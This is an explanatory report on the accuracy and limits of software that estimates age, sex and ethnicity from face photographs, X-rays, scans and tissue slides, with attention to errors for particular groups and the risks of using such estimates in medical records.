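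Picture quality affects some programs far more than others. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's program had an average error of 2.4 years on arrest photographs and 4.3 on border pictures, while the error of Regula's program rose only from 2.0 to 2.6. The border pictures have less contrast and often show people with their heads turned. Factors other than resolution also affect accuracy. For the same age group, a program from Brno University of Technology had an average error of 2.8 years on arrest photographs and 3.2 on border pictures, but 10.5 on visa photographs, which are much sharper than the border pictures.

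A medical assistant with a camera could take many pictures and average the estimates, which would remove some of the random variation. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran the programs on a one-minute video of a colleague, the estimated age changed as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses.

Averaging estimates from many images wouldn't help much with a person who looks older or younger than average, and an assistant that watched such a person for an hour would become more confident in the wrong age. NIST bought 1,991 self-portraits from the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose every day since 2000. The first six programs all overestimated his age by about five years, in photographs taken over a period of years. Across all 33 programs, the average error for Kalina ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years.

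### Region of birth and skin tone

NIST has each traveller's country of birth but not their ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a proxy. Hanaoka and colleagues grouped 34 countries into six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, South Asia, South-East Asia and East Asia. They left out countries such as the United States, Britain and France, where immigration makes birthplace a poor guide to ethnicity. The regional results therefore don't cover Black Americans or British-born South Asians, and none of the six regions is in Latin America.

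NIST's main regional measure is how many 17-year-olds a program estimates to be 25 or over, which means overestimating their age by at least seven years. The measure is based on website age checks. Rijo explains that a website with an age limit of 18 commonly lets people straight through only if the program estimates that they are 25 or over, and asks everyone else for stronger proof.

The rate of this mistake can differ greatly by region of origin. An early program from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology made it for 6% of 17-year-old men from Eastern Europe and 84% of those from West Africa. A new version, submitted nine months later, made it for only 10% of the West African men. The faces hadn't changed, so the problem was evidently in the program. For East Asian men, however, the rate stayed at about 37%.

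Programs also differ in which groups they get wrong, so a developer can't predict from the average error alone which patients will get bad estimates. Many programs put 17-year-old West African women at 25 or over more often than any other group, but one from the German company Dermalog did so for 31% of Eastern European women that age, compared with 14% of West African women. Regula's program did much better overall, but its rates were 7% for East African women, 2% for Eastern European women and below 1% for men from either region.

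These rates measure how often a program greatly overestimates young people's ages. They don't show whether it would also misjudge the age of a 70-year-old from the same region, or in which direction.

NIST doesn't publish errors by skin tone. Researchers usually sort skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, the source of the six skin types in the Skinmap atlas. Hanaoka and colleagues object that dermatologists designed the scale to describe how easily skin burns, that lighting and camera settings change the colour in a photograph, and that a network also responds to cheekbones, eyelids and lips. Their objections are sound, but skin tone could still affect accuracy because cameras can have trouble capturing dark skin well, which Hanaoka and colleagues note has caused failures in face recognition. A dim hospital room could make the problem worse, and the regional figures wouldn't show it because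 they come from portraits taken with proper lighting.

### What NIST's photographs leave out

All four collections come from offices, police stations and border posts, where people generally sit or stand in front of a camera. NIST hasn't measured errors for patients lying under ceiling lights, or for faces with an oxygen mask, swelling or injuries. Judging from the border pictures, such conditions would probably increase errors, but it's unclear by how much. An oxygen mask covers the nose and mouth, which hides much more of the face than turning the head does. Illness may also make a person look older, and FaceAge, a model for cancer patients, is meant to measure this effect.

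The software would probably give an answer anyway. Nearly all the programs in NIST's test returned an age for more than 99% of the photographs in every collection, including the poor ones. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that a neural network will process any array of pixels, whatever it shows. TimmaJ's program tries two face detectors in turn, and if both fail, it sends the whole picture to the age model, so it would return an age even for a picture with no face in it.

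### Sex and ethnicity

The best-known test of sex classification is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%.

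The companies then released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon's product, which the first study hadn't included, was wrong for 31%. The original figures therefore no longer show how accurate these products can be, but a hospital can't assume that every product has improved as much as Microsoft's.

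Part of the problem was that most public face collections contained mostly white faces. Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo built *FairFace* (2021) to correct this, with 108,501 photographs spread fairly evenly over seven groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, South-East Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Developers still train models on the collection, although newer models outperform the one Kärkkäinen and Joo released with it.

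TimmaJ compared six free models on 2,000 advertising images, none of which was in any model's training data. Three people had labelled each image using four racial groups.

| Model | Average age error (years) | Sex correct | Race correct (four groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimmaJ's models | 4.98 | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| MiVOLO v2 | 5.63 | 97.2% | no result |
| DeepFace | 6.42 | 88.8% | 74.4% |
| InsightFace | 7.23 | 91.2% | no result |
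| FairFace | 7.55 | 91.2% | 66.9% |
| CLIP | 9.36 | 97.2% | 55.6% |

The developer of the winning model ran this comparison, so the results call for some caution, although two rivals did better on sex. One was CLIP, a general vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP matches pictures with written descriptions and was not trained specifically to recognise sex, age or race. It tied for first on sex but came last on age and race. So a general model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, though today's medical assistants use far newer models and might do better.

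Smaller groups also have little effect on these percentages. The average F1 over the four racial groups, which counts each group equally, was 0.69 for the winning model and 0.57 for DeepFace.

### Why more categories mean more mistakes

GigaPevt's accuracy for ethnicity can't be compared with another program's unless both use the same categories. Mistaking a Vietnamese face for a Korean one counts as an error if East Asian and South-East Asian are separate categories, but not if the program sorts people into "Asian" and three other groups. Finer categories also leave fewer training photographs for each group, and the people who label the photographs disagree more often about the boundaries between groups.

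TimmaJ's model correctly classified 77.5% of held-back photographs from its training collections into seven groups. Its F1 was 0.90 for Black people and 0.85 for white people, but only 0.67 for South-East Asians and 0.61 for Latinos. In the real advertisements, the human labellers classified 10.6% of people as Hispanic, while the model classified 0.65% that way.

TimmaJ provides a statistical correction for group totals, but it can't correct individual labels. It estimates each group's true share from the observed shares and how often the model is known to mistake one group for another. The correction raised the Hispanic share to 2.6%, still a quarter of the labellers' figure.

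### Agreement with onlookers

Unlike NIST's tests, tests like TimmaJ's compare a model's age estimates with labellers' guesses. Half of the 2,000 advertising images were AI-generated, so the people in them have no date of birth, and the "age error" of 4.98 years can only be the difference from those guesses. The developer likewise describes the models' output as how a face is perceived rather than what a person is.

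Many training labels have the same weakness. Kärkkäinen and Joo paid online workers to label the FairFace photographs by eye. TimmaJ treats the ages in the other training collection, UTKFace, as exact, but its creators say they estimated the labels with the DEX program and had a person check them. A model's high score on the UTKFace photographs therefore partly reflects agreement with DEX, an older model.

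If a patient identifies as Latino but three strangers label his photograph "white", a model that predicts "white" is scored as correct. For age, developers can avoid relying on strangers' guesses by testing against birth dates, as NIST does. For ethnicity, they would have to ask the people in the photographs.

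## Can sex and ethnicity be read from appearance at all?

A developer who asked people for their ethnicity would have better labels, but the photographs might still not contain the answer. If an estimator puts a 70-year-old at 62, a sharper picture or more old faces in the training data might bring the estimate closer to the true age. Neither would help much in predicting from a face whether a patient has a uterus. Two people can have nearly identical faces and differ in this respect, so a program that gives both the same answer must be wrong about one of them. It can only learn which answer is more common among people who look like that.

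Age can also be hard to judge from appearance because people age at different speeds, but everyone has exactly one date of birth. Sex covers several separate facts, and ethnicity depends on how the person identifies. For gender, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, distinguish people who get the wrong label from a program, but for whom a correct one exists, from people who reject the categories altogether, so that no label would be correct.

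### What a doctor needs to know about sex

The bodily traits that make up a person's sex usually go together, so a single M or F is often enough. But a doctor usually needs to know about a specific trait. Chromosomes can explain infertility, hormone levels affect a blood count, and a pelvic scan is hard to interpret unless the doctor knows which organs the patient has. Before prescribing a drug that can harm a fetus, the doctor needs to know whether the patient could be pregnant.

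Even a correct "female" label doesn't establish whether a patient has a uterus, can become pregnant or has XX chromosomes. Many women have had their uterus removed, and many are past menopause. A woman with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes and no uterus, but looks female because her body can't respond to testosterone. In *Gender harmony*, a proposal for better health-record standards, McClure, Macumber and colleagues (2021) note that people with Klinefelter syndrome, who have an extra X chromosome, are typically classed as male at birth, and people with Turner syndrome, who lack all or part of an X chromosome, as female. Both conditions usually affect fertility, but neither can be identified from the sex label.

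A transgender man who has taken testosterone for years may have a beard and still have his cervix, uterus and ovaries. If a program labels him male, it gets his gender right. The male haemoglobin range is also the right one for him, because testosterone raises haemoglobin, so a result of 12.5 grams per decilitre would correctly count as low. But a diagnostic model that equates "male" with "no cervix" would leave out cervical screening. If he had severe abdominal pain, it might also omit pregnancy outside the womb as a possible cause, although he could still become pregnant because testosterone isn't a reliable contraceptive. A "female" label would fix both mistakes, but the model would then treat his haemoglobin as normal.

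When a transgender woman takes oestrogen and a drug that lowers or blocks testosterone, her haemoglobin usually falls into the female range within months, so labelling her "male" could make a normal result look like anaemia. Labelling her "female" gives the right range, but her doctor could then overlook that she has a prostate. Her treatment also lowers PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, which can make a worrying result look normal, and her doctor couldn't learn this from either label.

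Adding her medication list to the photograph wouldn't necessarily help, because doctors also prescribe spironolactone, which blocks testosterone, to women with acne who have ovaries and a uterus. They usually advise these women to use contraception because the drug might harm a male fetus.

Medical software often allows only one entry for a patient's sex. McClure and colleagues point out that DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has a single compulsory field for it. Imaging equipment uses that field to calculate radiation dose and how much of a radioactive tracer the body has taken up. A sex label guessed from a face could therefore change a measurement as well as its interpretation.

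### Errors for transgender, non-binary and intersex patients

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial services on 2,450 clear, single-face photographs from public Instagram posts, using the posts' gender hashtags as the correct answers. On average, the services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft correctly classified 98.3% of photographs tagged as women and 97.6% of those tagged as men. The average was 87.3% for trans women and 70.5% for trans men, for whom Amazon's service scored only 61.7%. The services could return only "male" or "female", so they could not correctly classify any of the 1,050 photographs tagged as non-binary, genderqueer or agender.

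Better training could probably close part of this gap. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies had trained their programs on few or no transgender people. Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people* describes Os Keyes's review of 58 papers, which found that more than 90% used only two genders and more than 70% treated gender as unchangeable. But if a program learned to label more trans men "male", its labels would match people's gender more often and be less reliable for predicting who has a cervix. Adding a third category wouldn't solve the problem for non-binary people, because they have no appearance in common.

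A sex label inferred from a face can differ from the medical facts. *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a review of operations that make a face look more feminine, describes a test of neural networks on photographs of trans women. The networks misclassified about half of the photographs taken before surgery and labelled 97% of those taken afterwards as female, although the surgery doesn't change a patient's chromosomes or remove her prostate. People shown pictures of trans women before surgery also misgendered them nearly half the time, so a receptionist judging by appearance might do no better than the networks.

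Newer models score well on gender, but only when measured against strangers' judgements. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports that every model in the study agreed with human labellers on more than 94% of 204,671 images. If the labellers and a model both classified a trans man as a woman, the model's answer would have counted as correct.

Images of the inside of the body have the same problem. In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a model to tell sex from hand X-rays, and it was right for 95.9% of patients in the main test. They then tried it on 44 people who were transgender or had conditions that affect sexual development, including intersex conditions, in which sex traits don't fit the typical male or female pattern. The model matched the expected label for 34 of them, including nine of the 11 transgender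 patients, whose expected label was their sex assigned at birth. It also labelled a woman with complete androgen insensitivity as female. The researchers counted this as correct because it matched her outward sex, but it would have misled a doctor who wanted to know her chromosomes.

In *Biological sex classification with structural MRI data shows increased misclassification* (Flint, Förster and colleagues, 2020), a model classified the brain scans of 14 of 15 cisgender men as male. It did the same for 7 of 8 trans women who hadn't started hormone treatment, but for only 9 of 18 who had. These groups are too small to show that the treatment caused the difference. If it did, the model's sex labels would partly reflect patients' medication.

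### Why ethnicity has no single correct answer

The US government treats a person's own answer about their race or ethnicity as accurate by definition. That answer can reflect things a camera doesn't record, such as religion and diet, which *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) counts as part of ethnicity.

A person's recorded race or ethnicity also depends on the categories available. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, compared the records of 4,333 children in Michigan with what their parents reported. One health system offered six racial categories, another 17 and the third 49. In the system with 17, 51 children were Middle Eastern or North African according to their parents' answers, which the researchers had simplified. The records listed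 33 of those children as white, which was the correct category under the US standard in force until 2024.

Categories differ even more between countries. In Brazil's 2022 census, more people chose *parda* (mixed or brown) than any other category, but a face classifier trained on the seven groups in FairFace has no output for it.

People also change their answers, and no classifier could match two different answers from the same photograph. Ouyang and colleagues compared 270,230 people's answers in the 2020 US census with their answers to another Census Bureau survey from around the same time, and 5.1% didn't match. Some mismatches may arise because one person fills in the form for a whole household. But Lu and colleagues cite a study in which 12% of US teenagers reported one race at home and another at school.

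Choosing a single category loses information about people of mixed descent. *Differences in COVID-19 Hospitalizations by Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity*, a study at a Honolulu hospital, let patients list all their races and ethnicities, up to twelve, before asking which one they identified with most. A typical face classifier divides a total probability of 100% among its categories, so a result of 50% "Black" and 50% "white" means that the two are equally likely, not that the patient is both. A program could assign several categories to one person, but training it would require photographs with more than one label per face.

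Health records are a poor source of race and ethnicity labels. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, surveyed the families of 561 patients at a children's hospital system in Kansas City. More than a quarter of the patients had more than one race or ethnicity, but the records showed this for only 35% of them. In another hospital's emergency department, *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* found errors in the records of all 15 non-Hispanic children whose parents called them multiracial, although more than 90% of the records for Black and white children were correct.

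Some errors in recorded race come from the forms used to collect it. Ouyang and colleagues found 125,350 patients with one race in their health record and several in census data. About 86% of them attended large practices with no multiracial patients on file, which suggests that those practices' systems accepted only one answer. Most of the records did list one of the patient's races, so they were incomplete rather than wrong.

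### How well staff judge race by eye

When nobody asks the patient, the alternative to a program's guess is often a guess by a clerk. Staff at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals recorded patients' race by observation until 2003, when they began asking patients instead. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, compared the old entries with the new answers for 966,152 people. The two agreed for 95.1% of them, but agreement varied widely between groups.

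| Group | Patients who reported it | Share of them whom staff had recorded correctly | Share of staff entries for the group that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 730,331 | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| Black | 177,541 | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Hispanic white | 39,330 | 83.0% | 76.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 13,025 | 35.3% | 86.8% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 3,459 | 31.8% | 48.4% |
| Hispanic Black | 2,466 | 26.6% | 19.8% |

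The overall figure is high because 94% of these patients were white or Black. Recording every patient as white would have been correct 76% of the time. Staff had recorded 58% of American Indians and Alaska Natives as white, and 47% of Asians and Pacific Islanders. The comparison also leaves out 7,347 patients who reported more than one race, because the old system had no category for them.

In other surveys too, observers' judgments of race did not always match people's own answers. Lu and colleagues cite a US health survey in which self-reported and observed race agreed for 98% of white people and 96% of Black people, but only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Interviewers' classifications matched people's own answers 61% of the time in a Latin American study and 75% in Brazil.

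These observers could often rely on more than a face. A clerk may see the patient's name and hear an accent, and Lu and colleagues note that accents affect how people classify others. A program given only a photograph has less information. It could still be more accurate than a careless clerk, but a fair test would have to compare both with the patients' own answers, using the same patients.

### The case for a labelled guess

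Clinicians and clerks already judge patients' race by eye, often without recording that they did. Freed and colleagues say that staff who feel uncomfortable asking about race may enter their own best assessment, and Cowden and colleagues report that registration staff at their hospital sometimes did this. An estimate clearly marked as a machine's guess would at least be easier to question. The VA's newer codes record both a patient's race and whether staff obtained it from the patient, from someone answering for the patient, or by observation. This let Sohn and colleagues pick out the self-reported values, and a hospital could add another code for estimates from images.

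Guesses from appearance can also be accurate enough when the categories are simple. When Sohn and colleagues reduced the categories to Black and non-Black, observation and self-report agreed for 97.8% of patients. Sex guessed from a face usually matches the patient's record because most people are neither transgender nor intersex.

Labeling a guess "estimated" doesn't make it more accurate. At the VA, staff entries of "American Indian or Alaska Native" were wrong slightly more than half the time, and four out of five "Hispanic Black" entries were wrong. A doctor would need to know the error rate for that group, which the label doesn't give.

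The label is also least useful to the patients whom staff mistook for white. Staff recorded most American Indian patients as white, and a doctor would have little reason to question that entry because "white" entries were right 97% of the time. Staff also failed to identify almost two-thirds of Asian and Pacific Islander patients. This could affect diagnoses such as obesity, for which British guidance sets a lower threshold for South Asian patients.

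Quaresmini and Zanotti suggest letting people correct a program's label, as they might correct a person who misgendered them. This would help when a program has already guessed, but a patient who can correct the label could have answered a question about their sex or ethnicity in the first place.

Li and colleagues recommend using estimated race and ethnicity as stand-ins in research on groups, but not as replacements for what people report. Even in that research, the estimates can miss most members of a small group. The researchers' methods, which didn't use images, identified only 16% to 33% of the Hispanic children in the test data.

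Appearance is the right thing to measure in research on how perceived race affects health or care. Lu and colleagues report that people whom others see as white tend to rate their health more highly, even if they identify as something else. A researcher studying whether doctors treat patients differently because of how they look would want to know patients' apparent race as well as their self-reported race. A photograph contains evidence of apparent race, and strangers' judgements would be a suitable check on an estimate made from it, although they are a poor check on a patient's identity.

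## How accurate are estimates from X-rays, scans and tissue?

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although the image shows neither skin colour nor facial features and radiologists generally assume that nobody can do this. They trained each network on one of three collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, with about 680,000 images in all. The networks learned to classify patients as Asian, Black or white, based on self-reported race. The researchers tested each network on unseen patients from the same collection and then on the other two collections. They also tried CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, where the networks only had to separate Black patients from white ones.

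| Image | Patients in the collection | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 53,073 to 90,518 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | about 0.9 | no result |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | about 0.9 | no result |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | no result |

Chest X-ray networks trained in one city worked almost as well in the other two, so they probably had not just learned a practice specific to one hospital's X-ray department. However, similar practices at all three hospitals could also explain the result.

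### Testing the obvious explanations

Racial groups differ on average in body build, illness and bone density, so a network could use any of these to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues tested each one separately. A model given only body mass index had an AUROC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. Among patients with a similar index, the X-ray networks still scored at least 0.92. A model given only the diagnoses for each X-ray scored at most 0.61, and the networks did about as well on X-rays with no abnormal findings as on the whole set. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together scored only 0.65.

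Dense bone looks bright on an X-ray, and Black patients have denser bones on average. When the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images, the AUROC for Black patients was still about 0.95. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

The networks could also predict race from degraded images. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUROC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Blurring lowered the AUROC more, to between 0.64 and 0.72. The networks still predicted race well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, leaving images that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognize as X-rays. They usually did nearly as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole, so the signal doesn't seem to come from any single part of the body.

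None of these factors explains the result by itself, but the evidence on disease is less convincing than the rest. A network can measure the size of a heart, whereas a diagnosis records only whether a radiologist called it enlarged. The low score for diagnoses may therefore understate how much a network could learn from signs of disease. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on Boston data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUROC fell to 0.75, a figure they list in a table but don't discuss. Balancing the data may have left fewer images for training, which could account for some of the drop.

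### When other traits stand in for race

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, got much weaker results from heart ultrasound. They trained a network on videos of 99,909 Stanford patients. Its AUROC for race was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

The researchers suspected that the network was recognising confounders, traits visible in the image and more common in one group than another. At Cedars-Sinai, for example, 53% of Black patients had heart failure, compared with 44% of white patients. A simple statistical model that used only a list of illnesses separated white from non-white patients with an AUROC of 0.62.

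To show how strong this effect can be, Duffy and colleagues built deliberately skewed datasets. In the balanced version, half of the white patients and half of the other patients were men. In the most extreme version, every white patient was a man and every other patient was a woman. The AUROC for race rose from below 0.6 to about 0.84, the same as the network's AUROC for sex. It rose because the network could predict race in that dataset by recognising sex, not because it had become better at recognising race. Skewing age had a similar effect, but changing the racial mix made little difference to how well the networks predicted age or sex.

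The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Both found that patient details such as age, sex and known illnesses predicted race only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62 in one study and 0.65 in the other. Predictions from heart ultrasound were only slightly better, while those from chest X-rays reached more than 0.95. Patient details could therefore account for much of the ultrasound result, but X-rays must contain other information about race.

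That clue may come from how staff take the picture. They usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, but often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from front to back. If staff X-ray one racial group in bed more often, a network that recognises the view has some information about race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research that found that recording settings, such as the view, are major contributors to race detection. It also cites Burns and colleagues, who identified race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their positions. Exposure settings change these counts, but so do muscle, fat and bone, so the Burns finding doesn't show whether the clue comes from the machine or the body.

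*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. Its developers compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled white with those it had labelled Asian. Differences between the two sets can suggest what the classifier may have used, but they don't prove that it relied on them.

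Gichoya and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because their networks still predicted race when all the images came from one machine. But staff can use different views and settings on the same machine. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) examines anatomy and image contrast separately in brain scans, but one of its datasets includes only 84 Black participants, so its results on race are less reliable. It is still unclear how much of the X-ray signal comes from the body. This matters to a hospital that wants to use someone else's model, because X-ray settings, unlike a patient's bones, vary between hospitals.

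### Age and sex from chest X-rays

Age and sex have a more obvious basis in anatomy than ethnicity does. The network in *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* responded most to the first ribs and the spine in people in their twenties, and increasingly to the heart and the arch of the aorta after 40. For sex, it relied mainly on the breast shadow and the lower neck.

Its average age error of 2.1 years came from very favourable conditions. The researchers used 66,643 X-rays from health check-ups at a single hospital in Taiwan. They removed images that showed lung disease, injuries, surgical conditions or implants. The people were 39 years old on average, and the test images came from the same hospital as the training images.

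*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test. It presents a way to reduce differences between patient groups in AI-written X-ray reports, but the method needs each patient's age, sex and race during training. To see whether software could fill in missing values, the researchers ran ready-made predictors from TorchXRayVision, a free software library, on X-rays from Boston and from a Spanish collection called PadChest. The predictors had been trained on other collections.

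Results from other scans are mixed. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh, 2024) tested embeddings from a Google model for CT scans, using chest scans from a US lung cancer screening trial.

| Images | Tested on | Average age error (years) | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, Taiwan | Same hospital, healthy adults | 2.1 | above 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, PadChest | New hospital | 6.2 | 0.984 |
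| Chest X-ray, Boston | New hospital | 7.0 | 0.955 |
| Chest CT | Same trial, ages 55 to 74 | 3.1 | 0.998 |
| Heart ultrasound, Stanford | Same hospital | 7.4 | 0.93 |
| Heart ultrasound, Cedars-Sinai | New hospital | 9.3 | 0.85 |

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the Taiwanese model would be within five years for about 93% of people, and the ready-made predictor in Boston for about 43%. Several differences between the tests probably contribute to this gap. The Boston and Spanish collections include sick patients, and disease can change the structures that a network uses to estimate age. The X-ray machines and image processing also differ. The Taiwanese group was young, and older people vary more in how their bodies have aged.

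No experiment separates these causes, and the two X-ray models also differ in design and training. The ultrasound study gives a cleaner estimate of how much a change of hospital increases error, because it tested the same network at both hospitals. The network's error was almost two years higher at Cedars-Sinai than at Stanford. Most of the ultrasound machines at both hospitals were the same make and model, so equipment is unlikely to be the main reason. The Cedars-Sinai patients were about seven years older on average, which may have contributed.

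The low error for chest CT, 3.1 years, partly reflects the narrow age range of the trial's participants. All were between 55 and 74, and the standard deviation of their ages was only about five years. Guessing the average age for everyone would have produced an error of about four years, so the scans improved on that by only about one year.

Bhosale and colleagues conclude that software can predict missing values reliably. Their figures support this fairly well for sex, at least for training data. An AUROC of 0.955 corresponds to about 88% correct labels if the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, which is worse than a good classifier achieves from a face. The age estimates are less convincing, because the predictor chose the wrong age group for 27% of images in Boston and 20% in Spain, even though the groups were broad. Such errors may be acceptable in a training set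 of hundreds of thousands of images, but not in a patient's record.

### Tissue slides

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest survey of tissue so far. It covers 1.3 million microscope slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Software divided each slide into small tiles and turned each one into an embedding. A neural network then learned which tiles to weight most heavily when predicting the patient's sex, age group or self-reported race. The researchers repeated this for 25 organs, leaving out sex for organs such as the prostate and ovary.

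The average AUROC was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. Results for individual organs varied so much that these averages are of limited use.

| Tissue | Patients | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 39,205 | 0.970 | 0.804 | 0.776 |
| Colon and rectum | 54,976 | 0.965 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Thyroid | 3,197 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.714 |
| Skin | 29,581 | 0.912 | 0.766 | 0.793 |
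| Breast | 37,426 | not tested | 0.882 | 0.750 |
| Lung | 2,715 | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.626 |
| Brain | 2,323 | 0.604 | 0.601 | 0.540 |
| Pancreas | 814 | 0.594 | 0.545 | 0.526 |

The pancreas results are close to chance, possibly because so few patients contributed samples. But the number of patients can't explain all the differences between tissues, since thyroid tissue gave far better results for sex than lung or brain tissue from similar numbers of patients.

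Results also differed between groups. The youngest and oldest patients were the easiest to identify, with an AUROC of 0.82 for people aged 20 to 34 and 0.80 for those aged 75 or over, but only 0.67 for those aged 55 to 64. For race, the average AUROC was 0.75 for Black patients, 0.62 for Hispanic patients and 0.54 for "Other", a category that combines Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and anyone who didn't fit the other four categories.

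The disease shown on a slide can indicate a patient's likely age or sex. For example, 30% of cases of fibroadenoma, a benign breast lump, came from women aged 20 to 34, who made up only 10% of breast cases overall. To account for this, Chen and colleagues grouped slides with similar diagnoses and measured accuracy within each group. The average AUROC fell by only about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age. Diagnosis, at least as described in the pathology reports, was therefore not the main source of this accuracy.

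Chen and colleagues don't know what explains their results. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra search the medical literature for possible explanations in three tissues, but didn't test any of these explanations on the slides. For race in skin, the candidates included pigment in the outer layer and differences in when doctors decide to take a biopsy. For sex in the stomach, they included differences between men and women in types of cancer and in reactions to *Helicobacter pylori*, a common stomach bacterium.

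The figures also depend on how the researchers trained the models. A different way of grouping cases during training lowered the AUROC for sex in colon tissue from 0.96 to 0.73, although the slides came from the same hospitals. One central service stained and scanned every slide, and the study included no outside hospital, so it can't show how well the models would work on slides prepared by another laboratory.

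### Chat models do much worse

Researchers trained all the models discussed so far on labelled images of the same kind as the test images. A general chat model can also accept an X-ray and answer a question about the patient's age or sex, but published tests suggest that the answers are close to useless.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026) gave the hand X-rays of 65 patients with fractures to four models from 2025. They asked each model about each case five times, in a new conversation each time.

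| Model | Average age error (years) | Sex correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13.0 | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 48.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 17.7 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3 | 49.2% |

Men made up 69.2% of the patients, so always answering "male" would have been more accurate than any of the four models. The image evidently contains information about sex, since Yune and colleagues' specialised hand X-ray model was right for 95.9% of patients, but these chat models couldn't extract it.

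Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LMOD+*, found much the same with eye images. They tested freely downloadable models, including ones from the InternVL, LLaVA, Qwen and DeepSeek-VL2 families. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the best model identified sex correctly 51% of the time. Many scored exactly 50%, the score a model would get by giving the same answer for every picture. For age, most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four categories, and the best, Qwen-VL-Chat, reached 35%. The age scores are harder to interpret because one of the four categories was for missing or inconsistent ages. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on other tasks but reported no age or sex results for it.

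Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may do better. Still, a developer can't safely assume that a chat model will match a specialised predictor just because both accept the same image. A model that answers poorly may still contain demographic information. Bhosale and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal signals of LLaVA-Rad, a model that writes X-ray reports, and the classifier predicted patients' demographic groups with 72% accuracy.

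### Why a high AUROC doesn't justify filling in records elsewhere

A hospital filling in a blank field needs a label, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. In the CT study by Zheng and colleagues, the best model for race had an AUROC of 0.856 for Black patients and 0.929 for Asian patients, but it labelled only 17.6% of Black patients and 24.8% of Asian patients correctly, compared with 98.9% of white patients. About 94% of the scans came from white patients, so "white" was usually the most probable answer even for a patient whose scan looked somewhat more typical of another group. Another model in the study labelled every Black and Asian patient white, despite AUROCs of 0.77 for Black patients and 0.84 for Asian patients.

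A developer can choose a cut-off that finds more patients from small groups, but that cut-off may work badly in another hospital where the mix of patients is different. Black patients make up 47% of the Atlanta X-ray collection and 5% of the Stanford one. The network that Gichoya and colleagues trained in Atlanta identified Black patients at Stanford with an AUROC of 0.97. If it classified 91% of Black patients and 91% of everyone else correctly in both places, its positive predictive value (the share of patients labelled Black who are Black) would drop from 90% in Atlanta to about 35% at Stanford.

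Different equipment can cause errors even where the mix of patients is the same. For example, a network might score patients from 0 to 100 and label anyone above 50 male. If another hospital's machine produces slightly darker images that lower every score by 20 points, the patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the network labels many of the men female.

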